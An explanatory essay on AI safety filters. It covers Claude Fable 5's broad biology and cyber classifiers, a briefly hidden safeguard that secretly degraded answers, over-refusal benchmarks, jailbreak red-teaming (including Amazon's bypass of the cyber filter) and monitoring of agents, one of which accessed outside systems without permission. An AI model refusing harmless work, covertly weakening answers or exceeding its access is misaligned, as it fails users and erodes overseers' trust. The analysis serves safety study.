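Anthropic has done so openly in biology. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose to send almost every biology question to a weaker model because it did not yet have a classifier precise enough to pick out the dangerous ones. Its earlier filters had been much more selective, and it has since narrowed this one.

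### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's current filters grew out of a system that Sharma, Tong and colleagues described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The "constitution" is a written list of what the filter should allow and block. The list might allow a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. A language model uses the list to write many sample requests and answers, and the researchers train the classifiers on these.

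Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for the prototype, which in this test meant one technique that would make the model answer all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype also refused a great many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power.

A revised version was far more selective, raising the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, though it added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 4.4 percent succeeded, compared with 86 percent against the unprotected model. One participant in a public challenge in February 2025 still found a universal jailbreak. By early 2026 Anthropic had upgraded the system again to catch more harmful requests at a much lower cost, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is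 the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

These early filters were close to the opposite of an engage-all policy. They blocked requests outright, but in biology they covered only a narrow set of weapons-related questions.

### Fable 5 at launch

By June 2026 Anthropic was no longer sure such a narrow filter was enough. It worried that well-resourced groups might use its models for highly risky research, and the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, they predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a simple virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The newest models outperformed specialised software, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

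Anthropic therefore broadened its filter because the model had become more dangerous, not because the classifiers had become worse. The greater danger raised H in the cost rule, which lowered the probability at which blocking makes sense.

On 9 June the company released one model in two forms. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. Flagged requests fell back to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model.

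The filters seem to have had low leakage. One outside tester sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. Participants in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

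Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Most of the interrupted sessions must have been harmless, unless attackers are far more common than anyone suggests. If one session in 10,000 were malicious, a 5 percent fallback rate would interrupt about 500 harmless sessions for each malicious one.

The rate also varies widely between users. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the model-testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 percent of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Another testing company, Artificial Analysis, saw fallbacks on about 8 percent of its tasks, mostly science questions.

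A tester who publishes as seconds0 gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions. Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 (36 percent), while Opus 4.8 answered them all. The classifier blocked every question in high-school biology, 73 percent of those in virology, and none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The test was small and captured a single point in time, so the gap between the two biology subjects may be due to chance. But a filter that was good at telling dangerous questions from harmless ones would be unlikely to block every high-school biology question.

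Users quickly found stranger examples. A writer for Understanding AI was downgraded after asking "What is protein?", though the question worked normally soon afterwards. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, collected reports of similar treatment for questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and prions (misfolded proteins that cause brain disease). In most of these cases the filter identified the subject correctly, since a question about mitochondria is about biology.

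Recognising a subject is much easier than recognising intent, so a company can block a whole subject fairly accurately even when it cannot find the dangerous requests within it. The classifier probably had a high k factor for separating biology from mathematics and a much lower one for separating dangerous biology from harmless biology.

The filter also made some clearer errors. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported that it had fired in new coding sessions when the user had typed only "Hello". It was probably triggered by a mention of disease in files or notes that the session had loaded in the background.

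Security specialists complained too. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains them, told CSO that the system had rerouted his routine work on incident response and basic forensics, the work of finding out what an attacker did. Anthropic later listed incident response among the benign uses that its classifiers are not intended to block. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

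### Why Anthropic hid one safeguard

The strongest criticism was of a safeguard that affected far fewer people. Anthropic had also restricted help with "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well, and the user would see no notice or change of model.

Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, quoted the relevant passage of Anthropic's safety document in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran, or making small changes to the model itself. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. It estimated that the restriction would affect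 about 0.03 percent of traffic.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for the secrecy. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that building a robust one takes time. The company said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

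The argument makes sense, because an attacker can use each visible refusal to locate the threshold. The company has to expect repeated attempts, so it also blocks harmless requests that are close to the dangerous ones. If the filter is invisible, the attacker receives an answer and must judge whether it is any good. Somebody whose training program performs badly can't easily tell whether the answer was deliberately weakened or the idea was poor.

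An honest researcher can't tell when a hidden filter has acted either, which makes each false positive much more harmful. A user who sees a notice can rephrase the question, use another company's model or treat the answer with more caution. Without a notice, the user may publish a misleading result or abandon a good idea. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hidden filter affects 3 harmless requests in 10,000 and a visible one affects 30. The visible filter still does less harm to honest users if a hidden false positive is more than ten times as harmful as a visible one.

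The secrecy also affects people whose requests the filter never touches, because they cannot tell that their requests were unaffected. Lambert wrote that he could not trust the model in his own field. Understanding AI reported a related concern that academics could not properly measure the model's abilities.

Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, argued that because Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research, the frontier would keep advancing and Anthropic's lead over everyone else would grow. Goldman reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the claim that companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolies.

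These objections have some force because Anthropic would be among the losers if somebody used Fable 5 to build a rival model, whereas the victims of a biological weapon made with it would be the public. Outsiders therefore have more reason to doubt Anthropic's estimate of the harm in this case, though its safety concern may still be valid.

The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and promised that requests flagged as frontier development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. That warning fits its original reason for hiding the safeguard.

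Anthropic kept the restriction. According to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company's terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models, and it now added a national-security reason. For example, it did not want to help foreign adversaries improve their AI chips. Willison welcomed the new visibility but would have preferred Anthropic to drop these refusals entirely. Lambert credited the company with changing quickly but thought it had not fully restored trust.

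Anthropic has since found another way to discourage probing, which is to make attackers pay for some of their failed attempts. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, in most cases the company does not charge for a request that a classifier blocks before Claude begins to answer, but it does charge if the request is blocked for biology, distillation or frontier AI development. Cybersecurity is not one of these exceptions. Honest users also pay for false positives in the three excepted subjects, though the company says false positives are rarest there.

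### The withdrawal and the stricter cyber filter

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

This was an engage-all policy in its simplest form. The company had to keep out one group but couldn't tell its members from anyone else, so it kept everyone out. The policy was also harsher than any of the filters, since nobody could use Fable 5 for any purpose, although older Claude models remained available.

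The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the cybersecurity filter. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic concluded that this was routine defensive work. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

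By that account, the requests belonged to the safety margin. Anthropic still trained a stricter classifier, which blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. It acknowledged that the new classifier would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

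If many other models can do the same thing, blocking it on Fable 5 does little to stop attackers, so the harm from the Amazon technique seems a weak reason to accept more false positives. But the stricter filter probably made it easier to bring the model back, and if the filter missed an attack, the model could now be shut down again. For most users, a model that sometimes interrupts their debugging is better than no Fable 5.

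Even after this change, Anthropic intended the cybersecurity filter to block only some cybersecurity work. It aimed to block everything in its prohibited and high-risk categories and a "large fraction" of low-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. The filter was supposed to allow benign work, such as repairing known flaws, unless that work fell into the safety margin.

### How the filters became narrower

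Anthropic changed the biology filter in early August. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's own tests, this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent.

Most of the benefit was meant for students, doctors and people asking about symptoms or laboratory results. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, now the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

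A filter can produce fewer false positives because it discriminates better or because the company has raised the threshold for blocking. Anthropic claims that its new classifier discriminates better, and says it checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. But it didn't publish leakage rates from before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better discrimination.

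The cybersecurity filter became narrower on 1 September with Fable 5.1. This model helps any user search source code for vulnerabilities, but the filter still blocks searches of compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code.

This gives the classifier an observable substitute for the user's intent. It is a less reliable shortcut than Iron Dome's landing forecasts, because anyone can download an open-source program's code and search it for flaws to attack.

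Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples and blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5's had. These results are better evidence than the biology figure alone that the filters have improved at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But part of the reduction came from a policy change, because Anthropic now permits searches it used to block.

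Fable 5.1 still blocked more defensive coding than Opus 5 did, again because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for the model that was better at hacking.

The latest version, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards as strong, and says vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2 instead. The company's current help page calls the safeguards "intentionally broad" and tells users to expect frequent fallbacks in cybersecurity, although Fable can help with routine tasks. In biology, a large fraction of dual-use requests still go to Opus 5. The restriction on frontier AI development remains, but covers only a narrow set of tasks.

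Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning get no fallback. For the other categories, users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the request or choose a weaker model.

### Was it better to launch early with a broad filter?

Anthropic argues that a very broad biology filter let it release Fable 5 sooner. A precise classifier takes repeated rounds of training and testing, and it has to withstand jailbreaks. Waiting for one would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology.

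The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users were comparing a model that fell back to Opus about 5 percent of the time with one that did so 1 percent of the time. He argued that the practical alternative was to use Opus 100 percent of the time.

The dates support this argument. The original biology filter was in place from 9 June to 6 August, and Fable 5 was available for about 39 of those days. If Anthropic had waited for the August classifier, biologists would have gained nothing, because they would have been using Opus either way, and everyone else would have lost those 39 days of access.

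Early release may also have improved the filter. Anthropic keeps traffic from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives. Real users ask things that testers would not think of, so some of the August improvement might have taken longer without their requests.

But the comparison with Opus leaves out one advantage of waiting, which is that an attacker can't misuse a model that nobody can reach. Releasing early is better only if the filter lets very little through, which is also the best reason to make the filter broad. A company that released early with a narrow filter would have to accept more leakage.

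Some critics, including Loukides, want less strict filters anyway. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the restrictions would hold back research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. He thinks that concentrating such capabilities in a few hands is bad for humanity overall. He could agree that a broad filter is better than a delay and still object, because he would prefer a model with fewer restrictions to either.

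To reject that option, Anthropic has to show that the possible harm is large enough. It says Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help with biological weapons that they couldn't get elsewhere, and that the result could be catastrophic. If that is right, H is enormous and a filter with many false positives is easy to justify for a few weeks. Outsiders can't fully check the claim because publishing the details would be dangerous.

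Lambert was angry about the hidden safeguard but objected less to the visible ones. Although he expected them to be frustrating, he thought Anthropic was within its rights and was at least being consistent.

The argument for early release also weakens the longer a broad filter stays in place. After a year, a company could no longer claim that it was only avoiding a short delay. Competition also gives the company a reason to keep narrowing the filter. Joseph Perla, who runs a company that directs customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Competitive pressure is probably weaker for frontier AI development, where some of the frustrated users are Anthropic's competitors.

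### How close these policies come to engaging everything

OpenAI and Google have had to make similar choices, although their published examples look more selective. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it took the precaution of treating the system as highly capable in biology. One classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then decided which answers to block. In February 2026, OpenAI began redirecting some suspicious cybersecurity requests from users of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2, a fallback much like the one Anthropic adopted for Fable 5.

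Google acknowledged in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was more likely than Gemini 2.5 Pro to refuse harmless requests. Those models are older, and OpenAI and Google may have changed their filters since. In June 2026 Understanding AI judged that Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, which would include OpenAI's and Google's.

Anthropic's own policies have varied a great deal in what they covered and what they did to a flagged request.

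| Policy | What it covered | What happened to a flagged request | How close to engage-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | Narrow set of weapons questions | Refusal | Not close |
| Fable 5 biology filter, June 2026 | Nearly all of biology | Weaker model, with a notice | Very close, within biology |
| Fable 5 cybersecurity filter, June 2026 | Offensive and doubtful work, plus a wide margin | Weaker model, with a notice | Fairly close for doubtful requests |
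| Original limit on frontier AI development | About 0.03% of traffic | Worse answer, without a notice | Not close |
| Suspension, 12 June 2026 | All users and all subjects | No access to the model | Complete |
| Biology filter since August 2026 | Much dual-use research | Weaker model, with a notice | Partial |

The June biology filter is the best match for the missile defender's policy. Anthropic could not separate the dangerous requests from the harmless ones, so it acted against almost all of both. It applied this policy only where it thought missing a dangerous request could be catastrophic, and left mathematics and most ordinary coding alone.

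Using a fallback model made that policy much easier to defend, because the loss from a false positive, c, was far smaller than with a refusal. The fallback is safe only if that model can't provide the dangerous help itself. Anthropic tested this indirectly for Fable 5.1 in cybersecurity, where the classifiers fired on all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability. The company concluded that an attacker using Fable 5.1 would get almost exactly what Opus 4.8 already offered.

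As fallback models improve, they will give honest users better answers, but they may also become dangerous enough to need their own filters. Anthropic warns that Opus already has its own safety systems, so a request passed from Fable to Opus may be blocked again.

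## What does over-broad blocking cost?

The harm a broad filter does depends first on how many harmless requests it blocks for each harmful one. Suppose a filter cannot tell the two apart, and one request in 100,000 is harmful. Blocking all 100,000 would prevent one miss but wrongly block 99,999 harmless requests. Blocking everything is therefore better than allowing everything only if a miss is more than 99,999 times as bad as a wrongful block.

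A company can improve these odds by blocking a single subject. Suppose one request in 100 is about biology, and all the harmful requests are among them. The base rate within biology is then one in 1,000, so a miss has to be only 999 times as bad as a wrongly blocked request to justify blocking the subject. Both base rates are illustrative, because outsiders don't know the real ones.

Missing a few harmful requests is a small loss if the filter otherwise distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones well. At the original base rate of one in 100,000, a filter that catches 95 percent of harmful requests and blocks 0.05 percent of harmless ones wrongly blocks about 53 requests for each harmful one it stops. It is better than no filter if letting a harmful request through is more than about 53 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

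### What to count on each side

Much of the harm that a malicious user might do doesn't belong in the cost of a miss, H, because the user could have done it without the answer. Let D be the damage from a successful attack, q₁ the attacker's chance of success with the answer, and q₀ the chance without it. Then

H = D × (q₁ − q₀)

If a textbook or a weaker model gives the same help, the two chances are equal and H is zero, however terrible the attack.

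Anthropic reasons in a similar way about jailbreaks. After Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, the company proposed scoring each jailbreak partly on its "capability gain", meaning how much more a user can do with it than with existing tools, including weaker AI models. The score would also depend on how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily other people could find it.

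A wrongful block can do almost no harm. Mowshowitz was annoyed that Fable 5 wouldn't discuss its own safety document with him, but Opus 4.8 took over and did a fine job. The same mistake can do more harm in an automated program. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, software that called Fable 5 directly got a refusal unless its developer had set up a fallback.

Blocks on medical research can do far more harm. Anthropic itself gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug whose developers isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Fable 5 would pass toxicology questions from a similar project today to a weaker model. If that delayed a useful drug, patients would suffer most of the harm.

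A few expensive cases can account for most of the average cost of a wrongful block. If 999 wrongful blocks cost users $1 each and the thousandth sets back a project at a cost of $100,000, the average is about $101. Suppose that an attack would do $10 billion of damage and that one request in 100,000 is harmful. At $1 per wrongful block, blocking everything is worthwhile if answering a harmful request would raise the attacker's chance of success by more than about one in 100,000. At $101, the answer would have to raise it by more than about one in 1,000. These figures are invented, but two people who agree about a filter's error rates could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about the average cost of a wrongful block.

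### How researchers measure over-blocking

One way to measure over-broad blocking is to count how often a model refuses harmless prompts that look dangerous. XSTest, the first benchmark for this, has 250 such prompts, including "How do I best choke an opponent in Judo?", and 200 harmful ones for contrast. A later benchmark, OR-Bench, has 80,000 prompts. Both cover general topics and provide little evidence about scientific work.

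*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) is a test, built for biologists, of how often AI models refuse protein-design tasks. It has 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set ask for the same task and differ only in the target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ such as the one that causes tuberculosis, or a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled germs. In May 2026 the researchers put each prompt to 19 models five times, and a panel of three other AI models classified most of the answers. Refusal rates on the prompts about ordinary human proteins ran from zero for several models to 91.5 percent for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model.

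The other method, counting refusals in real traffic, gives much smaller numbers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a new version of Anthropic's weapons filter on a month of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05 percent of them. The filter in *Constitutional Classifiers* had raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

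The two methods give such different results because benchmarks use requests chosen to be near the boundary, while most real requests are far from it. If one request in 1,000 concerned protein design and a filter blocked half of those, it would block only 0.05 percent of all requests. A company could truthfully report that figure even though the filter made its model much less useful to protein designers.

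The block rate also depends on whether it is measured per request or per session. If each request has an independent 0.05 percent chance of being blocked, a session of 100 requests has a 4.9 percent chance of at least one block. Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, fallbacks in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, may therefore sound worse than a per-request rate would. Real blocks cluster in certain sessions, so converting between the two rates is less simple in practice.

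Traffic figures also combine correct and wrongful blocks, and they leave out people who have stopped asking because they expect a refusal. Benchmark results depend on judgements about which prompts are harmless and which answers are refusals. In one study that used XSTest, a keyword search counted an answer about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal.

Readers also need to know which parts of a system a test covered. Anthropic tested recent models on harmless but sensitive requests in 16 policy areas, and the models refused between 0 and 1.54 percent of the requests. But it ran these tests without the classifiers it uses in production, so the figures exclude the effect of the filters that cause Fable's fallbacks. In the protein-design test, by contrast, almost all the refusals from Claude models cited a safety policy in much the same words, which suggested to Weidener and colleagues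 that a filter had produced them.

### Does a safer model have to refuse more?

OR-Bench compared 32 models and found that the safer ones also tended to refuse more harmless prompts. We would expect this if companies had equally good detectors and chose different thresholds. A better detector can reduce both missed harmful prompts and refusals of harmless ones, so the finding doesn't show that a company has to accept more refusals to get more safety.

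*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tests a filter called Jev, placed in front of a small language model, on 720 harmful prompts and the 250 harmless prompts from XSTest. With a lower blocking threshold, the system answered fewer harmful prompts but refused more harmless ones. A tiered version, which checked the model's answers to doubtful prompts, refused fewer harmless prompts than a simple filter but let more harmful ones through.

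The system prompt Anthropic uses on its website, a set of standing instructions to the model, has a similar effect. With it, Fable 5.1 helped with fewer harmful requests and refused more harmless ones. Another Anthropic document reports that, on cybersecurity coding tasks, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

Other results show a better trade-off between stopping attacks and refusing safe requests. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studied models that take an image and a question together, where the danger may appear only in the combination. Instructing one model, Qwen3-VL, to consider safety before answering reduced the share of successful attacks but made it refuse many more safe requests. A simple detector trained on signals inside the model stopped far more attacks with far fewer wrongful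 refusals.

| System | Harmful requests that got through | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model, no filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| The same model with Jev | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| The same model with tiered Jev | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Fable 5.1, no system prompt | 5.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1 with system prompt | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL alone | 41% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL with safety instructions | 24% | 22% |
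| Qwen3-VL with detector | 4% | 5.5% |

The three tests used different prompts, so the figures can be compared only within each test. The 22 percent is an average across three sets of instructions, one of which made Qwen3-VL refuse 56.5 percent of safe requests. With the other two, it refused 6 percent or less, but they stopped fewer attacks.

Cunningham and colleagues' new filter design also improved both figures. The rate at which testers found serious weaknesses fell from 0.0187 to 0.005 per thousand attempts, and the share of real traffic refused fell from 0.073 to 0.05 percent. The drop in weaknesses is less certain than it looks, because the new rate comes from a single weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the old rate, testers would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. But two intermediate designs also had lower rates than the old one on both measures,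 so luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The protein-design test is the most direct comparison between companies. Weidener and colleagues added 15 prompts that any well-protected model should refuse, because they explicitly request help making something more harmful.

| Model | Clearly harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 3.8% |
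| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 76.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 91.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.3% | 0% |

Grok 4.20 refused every clearly harmful prompt and hardly any of the harmless ones. Wrongful refusals more than doubled from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7. The newer model could not improve on refusing clearly harmful prompts, or prompts about toxins and the most tightly controlled germs, because Opus 4.5 already refused all of them.

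This is strong evidence that safety on plain requests does not require many wrongful refusals. But the harmful prompts in this test were not disguised, and a wide safety margin is partly a defence against disguise. Anthropic argues that a minor jailbreak will often unlock only requests within the margin, which are probably harmless anyway. Grok might leak more than Claude under a determined attack, but this test did not measure that.

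Weidener and colleagues also scored models on how much more often they refused the toxin and germ prompts than the harmless ones. That score is harder to interpret, because many of the toxin and germ prompts describe legitimate work. In one, the user asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which could be the first step towards an antidote. A refusal counts as safe behaviour, although a biologist might call it another false positive.

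### Who bears the cost

How much over-broad blocking affects biologists depends heavily on the kind of work they do. In the same test, the four Claude models refused 10 percent of harmless requests to predict a protein's structure but 84 percent of harmless requests to design an enzyme. They refused every harmless request to make a protein more stable, though that result comes from only three prompts.

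Refusals do more damage when a model runs a long series of steps without supervision. A protein-design program may predict a structure, design a sequence and simulate the result, and a refusal at any step can end the run. If each of five steps had an independent 10 percent chance of a refusal, 41 percent of runs would fail. A fallback model could complete some of these if it can do the work and doesn't also refuse.

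Broad filters can also obstruct people who are trying to prevent biological attacks. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening genetic designs for danger, tested several models on 100 harmless sequences and 100 that stood in for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 37 of the harmless sequences and 57 of the toxin stand-ins, and Claude Opus 4.8 declined 18 and 71. The older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 assessed all 200. Declining to assess a toxin is also a failure in this task, because the purpose of screening is to find toxins. By that standard, Sonnet 5 wrongly refused 47 percent of the sequences and Opus 4.8 about 45 percent.

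Security defenders have a similar complaint, and Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, notes that earlier model releases had annoyed them too. Defenders may be less persistent than attackers, because someone planning a crime has a strong reason to rephrase a blocked request 50 times, while an engineer with a deadline may just do the work without the model. If so, defenders can bear more of the filter's burden than its error rates suggest. The later changes to Fable's cybersecurity filter have reduced this burden but not removed it.

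For speakers of languages with little text online, the evidence suggests that models refusing harmless prompts is a smaller problem than models failing to refuse harmful ones. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three small open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9 percent of harmful prompts in the ten languages with the most text online, but only 43.9 percent in six with very little, including Swahili, Burmese and Yoruba. In those six languages they also refused 9.8 percent of harmless prompts, which is a real burden on honest users.

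The models' internal activity still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, so the models had not simply failed to understand the prompts. But the harmful requests scored lower than they did in English, and fewer reached the level at which the models refuse. In the bell-curve model, the threats' curve had moved down while the threshold stayed where it was. If a company used one threshold for all languages and lowered it enough to catch the harmful Yoruba prompts, it would probably block many more harmless English ones.

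Setting the threshold separately for each language avoids this. Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language to recalibrate a classifier, which then strengthened or weakened the model's tendency to refuse. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts grew from about 34 percentage points in the unmodified models to 54.5.

These were small models, and the large companies' filters may behave differently. Anthropic has published tests of harmful and harmless requests in seven languages, including English and Hindi, but not in any of the six languages where Aziz and colleagues found the worst failures.

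### Outside testers could not see the whole model

Fable 5's filters kept interrupting independent tests in June 2026, so testers had to decide whether to count a blocked question as a failure or let Opus 4.8 answer it. The choice hardly affected Fable 5's overall score from Vals AI, which was 75.1 percent with Opus 4.8's answers and 74.9 percent without them. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting blocked questions as failures lowered the score from 93 to 56 percent and the model's rank from second to 94th.

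Agents' Last Exam, which tests models on long computer tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of them. The system sometimes switched to Opus 4.8 halfway through a task and recorded the change only in a separate log. The pass rate was 22.8 percent on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6 percent on tasks it shared with or handed over to Opus. The filter did not choose tasks at random, so some of the gap may reflect harder tasks rather than a weaker model.

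This affects more than model rankings. Outsiders need to know what the unfiltered model can do to judge H, the main justification for the filter. If they can test only the filtered version, they have to rely on the company's account of the danger. Testers need both versions, though, because a high score for the unfiltered model would not show ordinary users what they will get.

Anthropic can solve much of this problem by giving testers special access. It already has outside groups test its models before release, sometimes in versions without the usual safety training. This helps, but some critics will object that Anthropic chooses its own testers. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private reasoning test because Anthropic keeps users' prompts for 30 days, not because of the filter, so special access would not have satisfied it.

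### Do blocked users go somewhere less safe?

Over-blocking could even reduce safety, if it drives people to models with weaker protection. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 answered nearly all the harmless protein-design prompts, but they also answered nearly all the clearly harmful ones. A biologist tired of refusals could switch to either of them, or to Grok 4.20 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered almost as many of the harmless prompts and refused nearly all the clearly harmful ones.

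Alternatives exist, but that doesn't show that people use them. Joseph Perla told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, but this was one executive's impression and doesn't establish that they moved to less protected models. Fallbacks also weaken the incentive to leave, because a blocked user still gets an answer from the same company.

If many honest users did switch to another model, their requests would be just as harmless there, so any loss of safety would be indirect. The cautious company they left might have less money for safety research and see less of the traffic that helps it recognise attacks. Security teams might also have worse tools.

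Malicious users who switch to another model are a more direct danger, but the risk of their switching is a weak argument against the filter. If the other model helps them equally well, answering the request would have added little harm, so H was already low. If the other model is less capable, the filter has still done some good by sending them there. The argument is stronger if the first company would have noticed the attacker and warned somebody, and the second would not.

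Companies could test for displacement with their own usage figures. Anthropic's biology filter was extremely broad in June 2026 and much narrower after early August. If broad blocking drives many users away, other companies should have received more biology questions in the first period and fewer in the second, after allowing for the weeks when Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone. Without these figures, displacement is a plausible harm but a poor basis for choosing a threshold.

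## When should an alarm from an AI monitor stop the work?

A filter usually judges one request or one answer and acts on it immediately. A monitor follows an AI agent through a session that may contain thousands of actions, and it often can't determine whether anything has gone wrong. An agent that copies a password file may be stealing the passwords or making a backup its user asked for. Someone has to read the session record, work out what the agent was doing and decide whether to let it continue.

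Monitoring the whole session helps because it combines evidence from many actions. If each action's score has a k factor of only 0.5, a single score is nearly useless. Averaging the scores of n independent actions multiplies the k factor by √n, so after 100 actions it is 5. The gain is smaller in real sessions because an agent's actions are not independent and a single harmful one may occur among thousands of ordinary ones. Waiting for more evidence also gives the agent time to do damage.

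### Reviewers' time is the inventory

Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a day, and in ten of them an agent does something seriously wrong. The company accepts 10 percent leakage, so its monitor flags nine of the ten on average. Each alarm takes ten minutes to review, so one reviewer can check 48 in an eight-hour day.

| k factor | False alarms per day | Real alarms per day | Reviewers needed |
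|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 43,000 | 9 | about 890 |
| 4 | about 3,300 | 9 | about 70 |
| 5 | about 100 | 9 | 3 |

A k factor of 3 was excellent for the missile defender, who needed an average of 1.3 shots against one warhead and ten decoys at the same leakage. For the AI monitor, the same k factor produces almost 4,800 false alarms for every real one, because only one session in 100,000 is bad.

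A company with 20 reviewers can examine 960 alarms a day. With a k factor of 3 and the threshold unchanged, reviewers who picked alarms at random from the 43,000 would find one bad session about every five days. If the company instead raised the threshold until only the 960 most suspicious sessions set off an alarm, the reviewers would catch between four and five of the ten bad sessions every day.

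In real reviews, flagged cases can outnumber serious ones by even more. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, the records of what the company's models did, for cases in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' systems without permission. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. At ten minutes each, one person would need more than 750 working years to read those. Anthropic had Claude read them instead. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as serious.

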